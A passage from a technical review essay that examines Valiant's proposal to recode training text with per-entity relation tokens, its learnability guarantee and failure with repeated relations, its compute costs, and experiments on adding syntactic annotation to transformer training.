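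These results suggest that learning a relational rule requires many kinds of examples, and that problems with few entities can still be hard. The models received labelled graphs rather than text, so the results do not show whether a language model would fail on the same problems.

### The same relations in other words

The wording of a problem can also make it harder for a language model. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) tested this with family relationships. One version states the facts in ordinary English, such as "Julia and Ben are siblings". Another version defines an invented word, such as "wug", to mean that two people are siblings and uses it to state the same fact. The entities, relations and number of steps are identical, but the models' success depended on the wording. Allowing the models to reason before answering often reduced the difference.

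*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) reports a similar pattern for nested personal relations. In one version of the task, at the second level of complexity, GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the relations had English names, but only 75 to 77.5 percent when the names were abstract. Llama 3.3 scored 70 to 100 percent with English names and 30 to 47.5 percent with abstract ones. o3-mini, which reasons before answering, was less affected, scoring 95 to 97.5 percent with English names and 77.5 to 90 percent with abstract ones.

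Neither arity nor chain length can explain these differences. The differences also mean that replacing ordinary words with unfamiliar artificial symbols could make a pretrained model less accurate at first, even if the symbols expressed the relations more clearly.

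## Would recoding the text to state its relations make the rules learnable?

Valiant's proposed scheme, the Unary Relational Integracode, keeps the ordinary words and puts artificial symbols beside them. It is "unary" because each added symbol describes one entity, and "integracode" comes from the Latin *integra*, meaning whole. A program recodes all the training text this way, and later every text that a user gives the trained model.

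### From sentences to blocks

An analyser first looks for relations. Within a sentence, it might find that Bob is the subject of "insulted" and Joe is the object. Across sentences, it groups mentions by the person they refer to.

The program then splits each relation into one token per role. Insulted(x, y) becomes Insulted¹, for the person who insults, and Insulted², for the person who is insulted. A relation of arity 3, such as "x gave y to z", becomes three tokens. These augmenting tokens enlarge the vocabulary by a factor g.

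Finally, each token of the text becomes a block of h tokens, made up of the original and h − 1 places for augmenting tokens. A text of N tokens therefore becomes hN tokens long. Valiant hopes to keep h at 10 or less. For "Bob insulted Joe. Sue likes Joe", the blocks for the three people would look like this:

| Position | Original token | Augmenting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| i | Bob | Insulted¹ |
| j | Joe | Insulted², Likes² |
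| m | Sue | Likes¹ |

Joe occurs twice in the text, and the analyser has to put Insulted² and Likes² together in at least one of Joe's blocks. The analyser therefore connects the two facts before the model reads anything, even if the insult is in chapter one and the affection in chapter nine. But a block of ten has room for only nine relations, and the main character of a novel takes part in far more, so somebody would have to decide which to keep.

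The left-hand side of the revenge rule, that x insulted some y whom z likes, now becomes a test with four conditions:

[Insulted¹ in block i] & [Insulted² in block j] & [Likes¹ in block m] & [Likes² in block j]

The rule concludes Revenges(z, x), so when the test succeeds, Sue's block should receive Revenge¹ and Bob's should receive Revenge². (Valiant's paper puts Revenge¹ at Bob's position in one passage and at Sue's in another, but only Sue's fits the rule.)

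Since the people can be anywhere in the text, the full formula for Revenge¹ at block m is an OR of such tests, one for every choice of i and j, which makes it a 4-DNF. None of its conditions mentions a name, so a learner that relied on them could apply the rule to people it had never read about, as long as the analyser labelled their names correctly.

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the full formula covers about a million choices of i and j for each m. If a block has nine places and an augmenting token can be in any of them, each choice needs 5,832 versions of the test, which makes about 5.8 billion ANDs. Valiant suggests that hashing might determine the order within a block. If this gave each kind of token a fixed place, about a million ANDs would remain. A transformer would not have to learn each AND separately, because it uses the same parameters at every position.

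The labels also come from the text. During training, Sue's block contains Revenge¹ only if the author wrote that she took revenge. If every block without Revenge¹ counts as a negative example, people whose revenge the author left out are mislabeled, which is the mistake Michael described. Recoding makes stated relations easier to use but does not supply the missing ones.

### What Proposition 1 guarantees

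Valiant's general result, Proposition 1, covers rules whose left-hand side is an OR of expressions like the one about Insulted and Likes, each with its own "there exists". An expression's arity sum is the total arity of its relations, which is 2 + 2 = 4 for the revenge rule. If k is the largest arity sum in a rule, some k-DNF formula over the recoded text correctly predicts the rule's conclusion in every scene where no relation occurs more than once.

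These formulas are PAC learnable because k-DNFs are PAC learnable for any fixed k. The proposition does not cover what a transformer trained by gradient descent would learn.

The condition about repeated relations is necessary because splitting a relation discards the pairing. Insulted¹ records that Bob insulted somebody, and Insulted² records that somebody insulted Joe. If the scene contains only one insult, these must be the same event. Adding the sentence "Joan likes Bill" breaks the corresponding inference for Likes:

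| Person | Augmenting tokens | Prediction of the formula | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted¹ | Target of revenge | Yes |
| Joe | Insulted², Likes² | None | Yes |
| Sue | Likes¹ | Takes revenge | Yes |
| Joan | Likes¹ | Takes revenge | No |
| Bill | Likes² | None | Yes |

Joan likes somebody, and somebody likes the man Bob insulted. The formula treats these two cases of liking as one, so it predicts that Joan will take revenge on the man's behalf even if she has never met him. If Ann also insulted Carl, whom nobody likes, the formula wrongly makes Ann a target too.

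The guarantee doesn't cover rules that use the same relation twice, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent". Any scene with a grandparent contains two Parent relations, so Proposition 1 never applies to a positive example. For "Ann is Beth's parent. Beth is Carl's parent", the formula happens to give the right answer, since only Beth's block contains both Parent¹ and Parent². If we add "Dan is Eve's parent", the formula wrongly makes Dan a grandparent and Eve a grandchild. Transitivity (if a < b and b < c, then a < c) has the same problem.

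Valiant replaces Insulted with the more general DoesBadTo, which also makes repetition more likely, because a relation that covers insults, thefts and lies will occur more often in a story than one that covers only insults.

### How much does the failure matter?

Valiant acknowledges the false predictions, using Joan and Bill as the example, but is not concerned about them because a trained network would learn a different function from this formula. Testing on real recoded text would verify that the learned function does not make this mistake.

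A trained model could do better than the formula because the original words are still in the input, and their order shows who likes whom in "Sue likes Joe. Joan likes Bill." But a model that recovers the pairings from word order has to do the binding that the augmenting tokens were supposed to make easier.

The augmenting tokens then contribute little, as the earlier passage with two insults and two friendships shows. Sue likes Joe and Dan likes Carl in one version, while Sue likes Carl and Dan likes Joe in the other. In both versions, Bob and Ann have Insulted¹, Joe and Carl have Insulted² and Likes², and Sue and Dan have Likes¹. Everyone's augmenting tokens stay the same even though the correct targets of revenge switch.

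Valiant's reply also weakens the theoretical argument, because the proof of learnability applies to a formula that is wrong about these scenes. The paper does not prove that the function that gets them right is learnable. Testing could reveal whether a model makes the mistake, but would not prevent it.

This would hardly matter if repeated relations were rare, because PAC learning tolerates some error. If only 1 percent of scenes contained a repeated relation, the formula would be wrong about at most 1 percent of them. Valiant doesn't estimate how common repeated relations are, but relations such as "told" and "gave" can easily recur within a page, and most common relations probably recur within 100,000 tokens.

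Valiant suggests that, as an extreme measure, the system could detect stretches of text with repeated relations and make no relational predictions there. This could work for isolated paragraphs. But to use a rule that connects chapter one to chapter nine, the system would have to treat everything in between as one stretch, and it would then rarely make any relational predictions.

### Numbering each occurrence

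The analyser knows who likes whom when it finds the relations, so it could preserve this information by numbering them. Sue's liking for Joe would produce Likes¹-1 and Likes²-1, and Joan's liking for Bill would produce Likes¹-2 and Likes²-2. The test would then require the numbers to match:

[Insulted¹-a in block i] & [Insulted²-a in block j] & [Likes¹-b in block m] & [Likes²-b in block j]

Joan now fails the test because the only block with Likes²-2 is Bill's, and nobody insulted Bill. The test still has four conditions, and it is correct no matter how often the relations repeat. For rules of this kind, numbering would therefore remove the restriction in Proposition 1.

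The number of added tokens depends on how many occurrences of each relation must be numbered. A system with 1,000 binary relations would need 2,000 role tokens, or 100,000 if it numbered up to 50 occurrences of each relation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on language models from the developer MiniMax, gives a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so adding 100,000 would enlarge it by half. Numbering up to 1,000 occurrences, as a whole book might require, would add 2 million tokens and make the vocabulary eleven times its original size.

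The formula also grows, because the revenge rule needs a separate test for every combination of a and b. With 50 occurrences, it needs 2,500 times as many ANDs. A learner that began by listing every possible AND of four conditions was already impractical, and its list would become about six million times as long.

Numbers also cause a version of the problem that new names cause, because a learner that treats Likes¹-37 and Likes¹-3 as unrelated symbols learns nothing about one from the other. Assigning the numbers at random in each document would at least give the learner a similar amount of practice with each number.

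Alternatively, the program could write the number as a separate token beside the role. This would add only 50 tokens to the vocabulary, but need up to twice as many places in each block and raise the number of conditions from four to eight. A transformer might still handle this version well, because Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem suggests that it can learn to match unfamiliar symbols from varied examples.

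Predicted relations would need numbers as well. If Sue takes revenge on Bob and Dan takes revenge on Ann, the model has to give Sue and Bob the same number, even though it predicts them in different blocks. It could identify all four people correctly and still pair them wrongly.

### Reading from left to right

In next-token training, the added labels can also reveal later text, a problem unrelated to repeated relations. Suppose the analyser processes "Bob insulted Joe. Sue likes Joe" and puts Likes² beside the first "Joe". This label indicates that somebody likes Joe, so the model can use it to predict that "Joe" follows "Sue likes". Training would therefore reward the model for using information that is unavailable when it writes a new story, because the analyser cannot label the first sentence using a second one that has not been written yet.

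To avoid this, the analyser would have to add only relations the text has already stated. It could put both tokens beside the second "Joe", which still satisfies Valiant's requirement that one block contain both. Sue's Likes¹ would also have to come later, because putting it beside her name would reveal the verb.

A similar problem affects the predictions. Bob's block comes first in the story, and a model that attends only to earlier text cannot use the part about Sue when it processes that block. It could predict Revenge² only at a later mention of Bob. A model like BERT, which uses the text on both sides, could fill in the token at the first mention, but is less suited to generating text. Valiant describes a classifier with outputs at many positions but does not specify its architecture.

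### How large is the recoded text, and what would it cost to process?

The main saving over the original version of Robust Logic is that the representation grows more slowly as the text gets longer. For a text of N tokens, the original method needs up to Nʳ variables to represent a relation of arity r. In a text of 100,000 tokens, that is up to ten billion variables for a binary relation, whereas the recoded text is a million tokens long when h is 10.

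However, one token corresponds to many variables. To treat the recoded text as a Boolean formula, Valiant represents each place by one variable for every token that could fill it. The total is N(|V| + (h − 1)|V′|), where |V| is the size of the original vocabulary and |V′| the size of the enlarged one. With the 200,000-token vocabulary and 1,000 binary relations, each word needs about two million variables. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs two billion, twice as many as the older method needs for all 1,000 relations. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 200 billion, a fiftieth of what the older method needs. By this measure, recoding has an advantage only in long texts. In practice, a language model stores only the number of the token that fills each place.

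Valiant's estimates of computation start from an ordinary transformer, whose cost for a text of N tokens grows as

dN² + d²N

where d is the length of the embeddings. The N² term comes from attention and the d² term from the small network in each layer. After recoding, the text is h times as long and the embeddings may be g′ times as long, to accommodate the larger vocabulary. Valiant hopes that the explicit relations will make learning so much easier that a method with a cost of only dN will suffice. The total would then be g′hdN.

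The table uses these formulas to compare the resources each option needs when N = 100,000 and d = 4,096, ignoring constant factors. The baseline, an ordinary transformer on the original text, is set to 1.

| Learner | h | g′ | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-cost learner (dN) | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Learner without the attention term (d²N) | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Learner without the attention term (d²N) | 10 | 10 | 39 |
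| Ordinary transformer | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Ordinary transformer | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

Whether the computation falls or rises a thousandfold thus depends on the assumption about the learner. Valiant also mentions an arrangement that needs less computation, in which each block becomes a single, longer embedding and the text keeps its original length. If those embeddings were twice as long as before, an ordinary transformer would need about twice as much computation to run. This would probably be the most practical version to try first.

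These figures do not include the analyser. Valiant expects useful analysis to take no more than a small fraction of the network's energy, but does not specify which relations the analyser should find or how accurate it must be. Finding the subject and object of a verb is routine, but marking Bob with Insulted¹ in "Bob called his flatmate a fraud" requires the analyser to recognise an insult. A program that does this reliably may itself be a large language model.

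### Would a cheaper learner be good enough?

Most existing models whose compute grows linearly with the length of the text replace the full record of earlier positions with a running summary of fixed size. *Physics of Language Models* compared such linear models with ordinary transformers of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The linear models matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks. But when they had to retrieve a birth year from a few statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens, every linear model scored below the transformers of its size. These models also keep the d² term, so their compute is still well above the dN that Valiant wants.

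MiniMax had a similar experience at a larger scale. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, an earlier model that mixed linear and full attention seemed to match full attention on standard tests, but larger versions were clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning. For M2, the developers tried restricting some layers to nearby tokens. On one retrieval test, both designs scored 99 with 32,000 tokens of text, but with 128,000 tokens the restricted design scored 72 and full attention scored 90. The developers kept full attention for M2, although VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that its successor drops full attention.

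All these models read ordinary text, and recoded text might be easier for them to process. In a scene without repeated relations, deciding whether Sue takes revenge requires very little memory. Her block must contain Likes¹, some block must contain both Insulted² and Likes², and some block must contain Insulted¹. A running summary can record the last two facts as yes-or-no entries, however long the text is. Valiant's hope for a linear-cost learner is therefore reasonable in exactly the scenes that Proposition 1 covers.

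Numbered tokens remove this advantage. The model now has to remember which numbers belong to people someone has insulted, and that list grows with the text. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) finds that a fixed-size summary limits how much a model can recall. Using numbers to restore the pairings would therefore bring back the kind of retrieval that linear models do badly, so a model may not be able to handle repeated relations while using little compute.

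The theoretical case against faster attention has weakened. The proof in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted in October 2026, as Chukhin (2026) recounts in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*. Other proofs, which *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) lists, rely on the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which Chukhin notes remains open. Under this hypothesis, no method can search two lists of n strings of zeros and ones for a pair, one from each list, that never have a one in the same place, in substantially fewer than n² steps. These proofs concern the time needed to compute attention, which a different kind of learner might not need to do.

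### Claimed gains within a call, between calls and across layers

Valiant gives the example of asking whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. People and recent language models can answer without having read about the topic, presumably by chaining rules they learned separately. Valiant expects the recoding to help with such reasoning in three places.

The most direct gain is within a single call (one run of the trained model). If the model has learned the revenge rule, it can read a new story with a suitable insult and friendship and add Revenge¹ and Revenge² to the right blocks. The layout may suit a transformer because each entity's relations are right next to its name. *Physics of Language Models* tested Canon layers, which add to each position's state a weighted sum of that state and the states of the three positions before it. Such a layer could combine a block of four tokens in one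 step. Canon layers add less than 0.2 percent to a model's parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter transformer with them needed about 30 percent fewer training tokens to reach the same score on a test of general knowledge.

The model would output augmenting tokens along with ordinary ones, and the next call could use them. Valiant argues that current models lose any relations they have worked out internally when they move on to the next token. This is only partly true because, as *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes, standard attention retains the keys and values of all earlier positions, so later tokens can still use much of what the model computed there.

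A transformer can pass a result from its upper layers back to its lower ones only by writing a token. A Revenge¹ token would enter the next call at the first layer, so every later layer could use it. Chain of thought already passes results back this way in ordinary words, and Valiant counts it as an example of chaining between calls. The augmenting tokens would be shorter than written reasoning and have a fixed meaning.

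The tokens would also be less precise than a sentence. Valiant concedes that when there are several acts of revenge, the predictions identify the avengers and the targets but not which avenger acted against which target. Suppose the next rule is that people avoid those who have taken revenge on them. If the first call has marked Sue and Dan as avengers and Bob and Ann as targets, the tokens don't determine whether Bob should avoid Sue or Dan, whereas the sentence "Sue took revenge on Bob" would.

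The third possibility, which Valiant describes as more speculative, is that a network might chain rules across its layers. The lower half could apply one rule and the upper half another. For example, a second rule might be that x flees if somebody powerful takes revenge on x. Substituting the revenge rule into it gives

∃y ∃z Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y) & Powerful(z) ⇒ Flees(x)

This has an arity sum of 5, so Proposition 1 also gives a formula for the combined rule, with one more condition than before. A network could learn this longer rule directly, or learn the two short ones and combine them.

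The failures of ordinary transformers on two-hop questions give reason to doubt that training alone would find the combination. Recoding puts the relations that a text states into the first layer, but the predicted revenge would exist only as an internal state halfway up the network. The upper layers would have to recognise it in whatever form the lower layers had produced. *Physics of Language Models* argues more generally that what a model learns in training matters more than what a mechanism can express, and Proposition 1 is about what a formula can express.

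### No experiment so far

The paper, dated May 12, 2026, reports no experiment with the recoding, and Valiant writes that the proposal needs empirical validation. (A small 2008 experiment used Robust Logic to predict missing words, but encoded the relations differently.) The abstract for Valiant's May 15 talk on the proposal, on ACM EIGTRUST's *Webinar Speakers* page, mentions new results and "certain soundness guarantees" for chained rules, but no test. In the paper, though, Valiant attributes the guarantees to Robust Logic and calls the recoding a heuristic and partial way of realising it.

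No later version or independent test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Researchers could run a first test inexpensively by training the same small transformer on plain, recoded and numbered versions of artificial stories, with equal computation for each, and then testing it on stories with new names. Some of the stories would need to include several people who insult and like one another, because the three versions should differ most in those cases.

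## Do annotations of grammar, roles and entities help in practice?

Valiant's recoding has not yet been tested, but researchers have been adding other linguistic information to text for years. In an early experiment in 2008, Valiant and Loizos Michael used Robust Logic to predict a deleted word from the rest of its sentence, for 268 different words in a collection of half a million sentences. The baseline version learned rules about the words and parts of speech within a fixed distance of the gap, a method that had worked well on many language tasks. A fuller version also learned rules about relations, such as which noun was the subject of which verb, and chained them together. It predicted the missing words measurably better.

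The experiment was small enough to run on a laptop. The program did not identify which mentions in different sentences referred to the same person, so it could not have connected an insult in one sentence with affection in another. The baseline was also much weaker than a transformer, which can attend to every word in a sentence and may find the subject and object without annotations. The gain suggests that relations help predict words in a way that nearby words do not, but it leaves open whether a transformer needs those relations to be annotated.

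### Writing the grammar into the text

Many tests with transformers add grammatical tags to the text. A parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) marks where each phrase begins and ends. In a simple version, "Bob insulted Joe" becomes "(S Bob (VP insulted Joe VP) S)", where S stands for sentence and VP for verb phrase. The model then learns to predict these tags along with the words.

As in Valiant's scheme, a separate program adds tokens and leaves the original words in place. But the tags describe one sentence at a time and do not name roles. Joe is the victim in both "Bob insulted Joe" and "Joe was insulted by Bob", but he is inside the verb phrase only in the first. Valiant's analyser would give him the token Insulted² in both.

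*Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers trained on plain text with transformers trained on tagged text. The models had 252 million parameters and were trained on about 40 million words of news. They were tested on SG (syntactic generalisation), a set of 31 test suites that check whether a model gives a word a lower probability where people would find it more surprising. Averaged over 100 training runs, the score was 69.5 percent with plain text and 80.2 percent with tagged text. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and far more training text, scored 79.7 percent.

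Some of this gain comes from a separate program used in the test. A tagged model gives a probability to a sentence together with its tags, so the researchers had another program propose parse trees for each test sentence and added up the model's probabilities for them. Sensible proposals make the test easier, so the comparison does not isolate what the model learned in training. It is still a fair guide to how a complete system might perform, because Valiant's scheme would also run an analyser on every text a user supplies.

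The tags also had to be right, because bad annotation can be worse than none. Sartran and colleagues trained further models on trees with a deliberately false structure, and these models' SG scores fell to between 53 and 64 percent, below the score for plain text. Those trees were wrong in nearly every sentence, so a good parser's occasional mistakes should do much less damage.

A stricter design, the Transformer Grammar that gives the paper its title, compresses each finished phrase into a single state and hides the phrase's words from later positions. It scored 82.5 percent on SG but was worse at predicting whole documents, with a perplexity of 26.3, against 23.1 for plain text and 22.1 for ordinary tagged text (lower is better). Compared with the ordinary tagged model, it did especially badly on rare words and on words that had last appeared in an earlier sentence, which it could no longer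 look up and copy. A model needs that kind of look-up to connect Sue to an insult several chapters back. Valiant's recoding avoids the problem by keeping all the original words accessible.

Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, compared sixteen designs that combine phrases explicitly, using models about the size of GPT-2 small. Twelve beat the plain-text model on SG by between 9 and 18 points, and the other four did much worse than it. Neither these sixteen models nor one that simply read tagged text predicted documents as well as the plain-text model. However, the perplexities of the models that use trees are upper bounds, because the researchers could add up only some of the possible trees for each sentence, so the true gap is smaller and may not exist. Sartran and colleagues found that ordinary tags improved prediction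 slightly, even though their perplexities were also upper bounds. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues' trees had no labels such as S and VP.

The model that simply read tagged text also wrote the best summaries of news articles, with an average word-overlap score of 20.9 against 18.8 for the plain-text model. On a dialogue task, it scored 11.0 against 10.4. Zhao and colleagues point out that this model received a parse of each article, which the plain-text model did not. Its input was also longer.

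### More information, or more computation?

The length matters because a transformer does more computation on a longer text. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by giving some models dummy tokens instead of tags. A dummy token is always the same and contains no information about the sentence, but it gives the model another position at which to compute. The count from 1 to 300 that helped Gemini with two-hop questions is similar.

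Their largest models had a billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Tags made the text about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times as long in a format that repeated every closing tag. Dummy tokens made it two or three times as long. The table shows average accuracy on 11 tests of knowledge and reasoning, followed by results on two grammar tests. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

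| Training text | 11 tests | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.2 | 79.7 | 88.0 |
| Tags | 53.6 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| Tags, with closing tags repeated | 55.9 | 81.0 | 89.0 |
| One dummy token after each text token | 55.2 | 80.8 | 86.5 |
| Two dummy tokens after each text token | 55.8 | 80.4 | 86.6 |

The better tag format gained 2.7 points over plain text on the 11 tests, and two dummy tokens gained 2.6. These two models differed significantly on only two tests. The tagged model was better at yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the dummy-token model was better at choosing how a passage continues. The closest test to binding is WinoGrande, in which a model must work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Accuracy was 58.2 percent with plain text, 63.4 percent with the better tags and 62.6 percent with two dummy tokens, so most of the gain did not require annotation.

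Repeating a closing tag adds no information either, but it raised the average by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.4 for adding the tags in the first place. How a tree is written can thus affect scores more than whether it is included at all. In smaller models, Wang and colleagues found that dropping the opening tags raised SG scores but made summaries worse, so no single notation was best for everything.

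Tags did help with grammar. On SG, both tagged models beat both models with dummy tokens, and the dummy tokens lowered the score. In a model with 100 million parameters trained on much less text, correct tags raised BLiMP accuracy from 70.8 to 81.0 percent, while the same tags in shuffled positions lowered it to 67.8 percent. The information in the tags therefore mattered for grammar, but made little difference on the broader tests at the largest scale.

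This complicates any test of Valiant's recoding, which replaces each original token with a block of ten and so gives the model nine extra positions at which to compute. If a model did better on recoded text than on plain text, the extra positions might be the whole reason.

### Annotation that the model sees only in training

A model can also learn from parse trees without receiving them as input. Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025), in *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, left the text unchanged and used the trees to train the model to represent each phrase in its internal states independently of the words around it. In "he is very happy now", for example, this applies to "very happy" but not to "is very", which isn't a phrase.

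Let hⱼ be the state of a few chosen attention heads after word j, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of hⱼ that overlaps with another state h leaves hⱼ − (hⱼ·h)h, and the length of this remainder measures how independent the two states are. The score of the span from word i to word j adds up two such lengths:

score(i, j) = ‖hⱼ − (hⱼ·hᵢ₋₁)hᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖hⱼ₊₁ − (hⱼ₊₁·hⱼ)hⱼ‖

The score for a span of words has two terms. One compares the model's state at the end of the span with its state just before the span begins, and the other compares the state at the end of the span with the state one word later. "Is very happy" can split into "is" and "very happy" or into "is very" and "happy". The method adds the scores of the two parts of each split and penalises the model unless the correct split scores well above the others. Training combines this penalty with the usual one for next-word prediction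 errors. After training, the model is an ordinary transformer that needs no parser or extra tokens.

On the same news collection that Sartran and colleagues used, the penalty raised SG accuracy from 71.9 to 80.0 percent, about as much as tagging the text did. Penalties based on random trees left it at 71.8 percent. The parse-based penalty raised perplexity slightly on that kind of text, from 21.6 to 22.3, but lowered it from 49.1 to 44.6 on a different collection. A model trained with the penalty on half the text scored 4.4 points higher than an ordinary model trained on all of it. Parsing only 1 percent of the text still produced some gain.

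The effect was larger still on an artificial task in which small transformers had to turn statements into questions. Ordinary models averaged 42.1 percent on the test sentences after 500,000 training steps. Models with the penalty averaged 99.6 percent and reached their final level about ten times faster. Trees can therefore help a model learn a general rule that it usually wouldn't learn from ordinary training, at least when the rule is about sentence structure.

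The benefit was much smaller for a model that had already been trained on a great deal of text. Nandi and colleagues continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on the parsed news. It scored 83.9 percent on SG without the penalty and 85.5 percent with it. They suggest that what a model learns in large-scale pretraining is hard to change.

The penalty also made the Llama model less dependent on shortcuts. Fine-tuning the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another lowered its accuracy on MoNLI, a set of problems that models that have learned shortcuts tend to fail, from 50.3 percent to 1.9 percent. With the penalty, accuracy fell only to 43.5 percent. The trees prevented most of the drop, but they did not teach the model to solve these problems, because it still did worse than before fine-tuning.

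### Roles and entities

For relational rules, a parse tree is useful only if it helps a model learn who did what to whom. Yoshida and Oseki tested this in *Learning Argument Structures with Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*. They used Japanese, where the verb comes last and short particles show the role of each noun. In the Japanese for "Ken took Naomi to school", *o* marks Naomi as the one taken and *ni* marks the school as the destination, so using *ni* for both is a mistake.

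Yoshida and Oseki trained several models from scratch on 67,018 sentences and checked whether they assigned a higher probability to the correct version of a sentence. A GPT-2 model trained on the words alone did so 86.4 percent of the time. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one word after another, did so every time when it also learned to build parse trees. The trees had no role labels, so the network must have learned from structure and particles what each verb requires.

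The models also responded to the mistake at different points in the sentence. For the network with trees, the largest difference between the right and wrong sentences came at Naomi's particle, where the error is. For a recurrent network without trees, it came at the second *ni* in a row. A repeated *ni* is an unreliable sign of an error, because two are fine in a sentence like "Ken went to school at dawn". GPT-2 showed no significant difference between the two places.

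The test had only 22 pairs of sentences, so GPT-2 trailed by about three pairs. The winning network also differed from GPT-2 in its design, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the design from that of the trees. On a related rule that forbids two nouns with *o* in one clause, GPT-2 scored 95.5 percent and the network with trees 98.5 percent.

Valiant's tokens would also have to name relations between people, and finding those relations is a separate task. Efeoglu and Paschke (*The 1st Joint Workshop on Large Language Models and Structure Modeling*, ACL, 2025) describe how general-purpose language models struggle to name the relation between two entities when the sentence does not make it obvious. Fine-tuning on labelled examples helped substantially. Flan-T5 Large, the smallest of their three models, did better than the other two, which each have 7 billion parameters. An analyser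 may therefore not need to be very large, but somebody has to label examples of the relations it should recognise.

These sentences already contained both entities. An analyser for stories would also have to link different mentions of the same person, which is called coreference. Semantic role labels mark who acts and who is acted on. Both kinds of annotation are closer to Valiant's tokens than a parse tree is, because role labels treat active and passive sentences alike and coreference links can reach across chapters. The results for parse trees may therefore underestimate how much fuller annotation could help, though mistakes about who is who would also do more harm.

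### Would enough plain text do the same job?

The main objection to annotation is that a large model already learns the structure of language from plain text, while a parser adds extra processing and errors. The organisers of the ACL workshop raised the same doubt about their own field, asking whether modelling linguistic structure is still necessary when pretraining on plain text works so well.

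Transformers learn a lot of grammar from plain text. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on what these models know about syntax. On the grammar benchmark BLiMP, the best model equalled or beat people in 7 of 11 categories, and larger models with more training text generally did better. The typical model was weaker on grammar that involves meaning. Median accuracy was above 85 percent for every kind of agreement, such as that between subject and verb, but below 75 percent for which nouns a verb can take and for which noun a word like "themselves" refers to. These weaker areas are closest to what relational rules require. However, the review covers articles up to July 2025, and 58 percent of its results come from BERT and its variants, so current models may have fewer such weaknesses.

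Wang and colleagues' results provide more direct evidence. The table below shows how many points the simpler tags added to the plain-text score at each scale.

| Parameters | Training text | Gain on BLiMP | Gain on SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | BBC news, 0.8 billion distinct tokens | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| 500 million | BBC news, 0.8 billion distinct tokens | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion | Web pages, about 100 billion tokens | 2.1 | 1.9 |

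On SG, most of the advantage disappeared when a larger model was trained on the same text. On BLiMP, making the model five times larger did not change the advantage, which shrank only when the text also grew more than a hundredfold. The web pages also covered more subjects than the news, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. Even so, the pattern is what we would expect if the objection is right, and it fits the small gain Nandi and colleagues obtained with a pretrained Llama model.

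Valiant grants that recoding may have little to offer where data are effectively unlimited or where a computer can generate them, but argues that reasoning matters most in new situations, where a learner has few similar cases to draw on. Valiant adds that people can learn from being told something once, and expects the recoding to help a model do the same, because explicit relations would leave less of an instruction to interpretation. The model could then act on the instruction without having seen thousands of similar ones.

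Some results suggest that structure is more useful when text is scarce. Nandi and colleagues' models needed less than half as much text to reach the same level of grammar, and Yoshida and Oseki found a difference after training on only 67,018 sentences. Graichen and colleagues estimate that accuracy falls by about 7 percentage points with each step down a scale of digital support for languages. Annotation might help most in languages with little digital support, but these are also the least likely to have a good parser.

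However, the advantage of the tree penalty grew as Nandi and colleagues increased the text from 10 percent of their news collection to all of it. A model may need a certain amount of text before the trees help, and they may stop helping once it has much more.

The size of the training text is also a poor measure of what Valiant has in mind. A model could be trained on the whole web and still be asked a question that nobody has written about. Karmim and colleagues' models could recall facts but not combine them, and more biographies of the same kind would probably not have helped. Both sides could therefore be right, since models could learn grammar well enough from plain text and still be unable to combine relations in new ways. BLiMP and SG cannot settle this, because they test sentences one at a time.

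Nandi and colleagues report that a widely used parser scored 94.7 out of 100 on news but 87.7 on questions, so parsers make more errors on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Their own models were trained with automatic parses of news. When the researchers extracted parse trees from the models' internal states, the models scored 91.6 and 94.5 on the same questions but only 88.4 and 89.1 on news. Models trained on imperfect parses can apparently be more accurate than a parser on some kinds of text, but not on all. Wang and colleagues did not measure how parse quality affected their results.

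### The missing experiment

Wang and colleagues have come closest to running the experiment that would settle this question. But their tags mark phrases instead of roles, and they never tested on combinations of relations withheld from training.

A comparison of plain and recoded text would need two more versions, one with dummy tokens in place of the role tokens and one with the role tokens shuffled among the entities to test whether correct labels matter. Because the plain version is shorter, its model should receive more text or more parameters until it uses as much computation as the recoded version, including the analyser's. Wang and colleagues matched the length of their texts only approximately. In their 500-million-parameter comparison, the simpler tags used 23 percent more positions than the matching dummy tokens.

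The researchers would also have to control which relations occur together in the training text. For example, it might include friends' employers and mothers' birthplaces, but never a friend's birthplace. They would then test the model by giving it facts about new people and asking where somebody's friend was born.

Repeating the comparison with increasing amounts of text would distinguish the two views. If plain text is enough, the advantage of annotation should disappear for both the familiar and the withheld combinations. If Valiant is right, it should shrink for the familiar combinations but remain for the withheld ones. Gradually adding errors to perfect labels would show how accurate an analyser has to be for annotation to be worth the effort.

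## Can rewritten training text or written-out reasoning do the same job?

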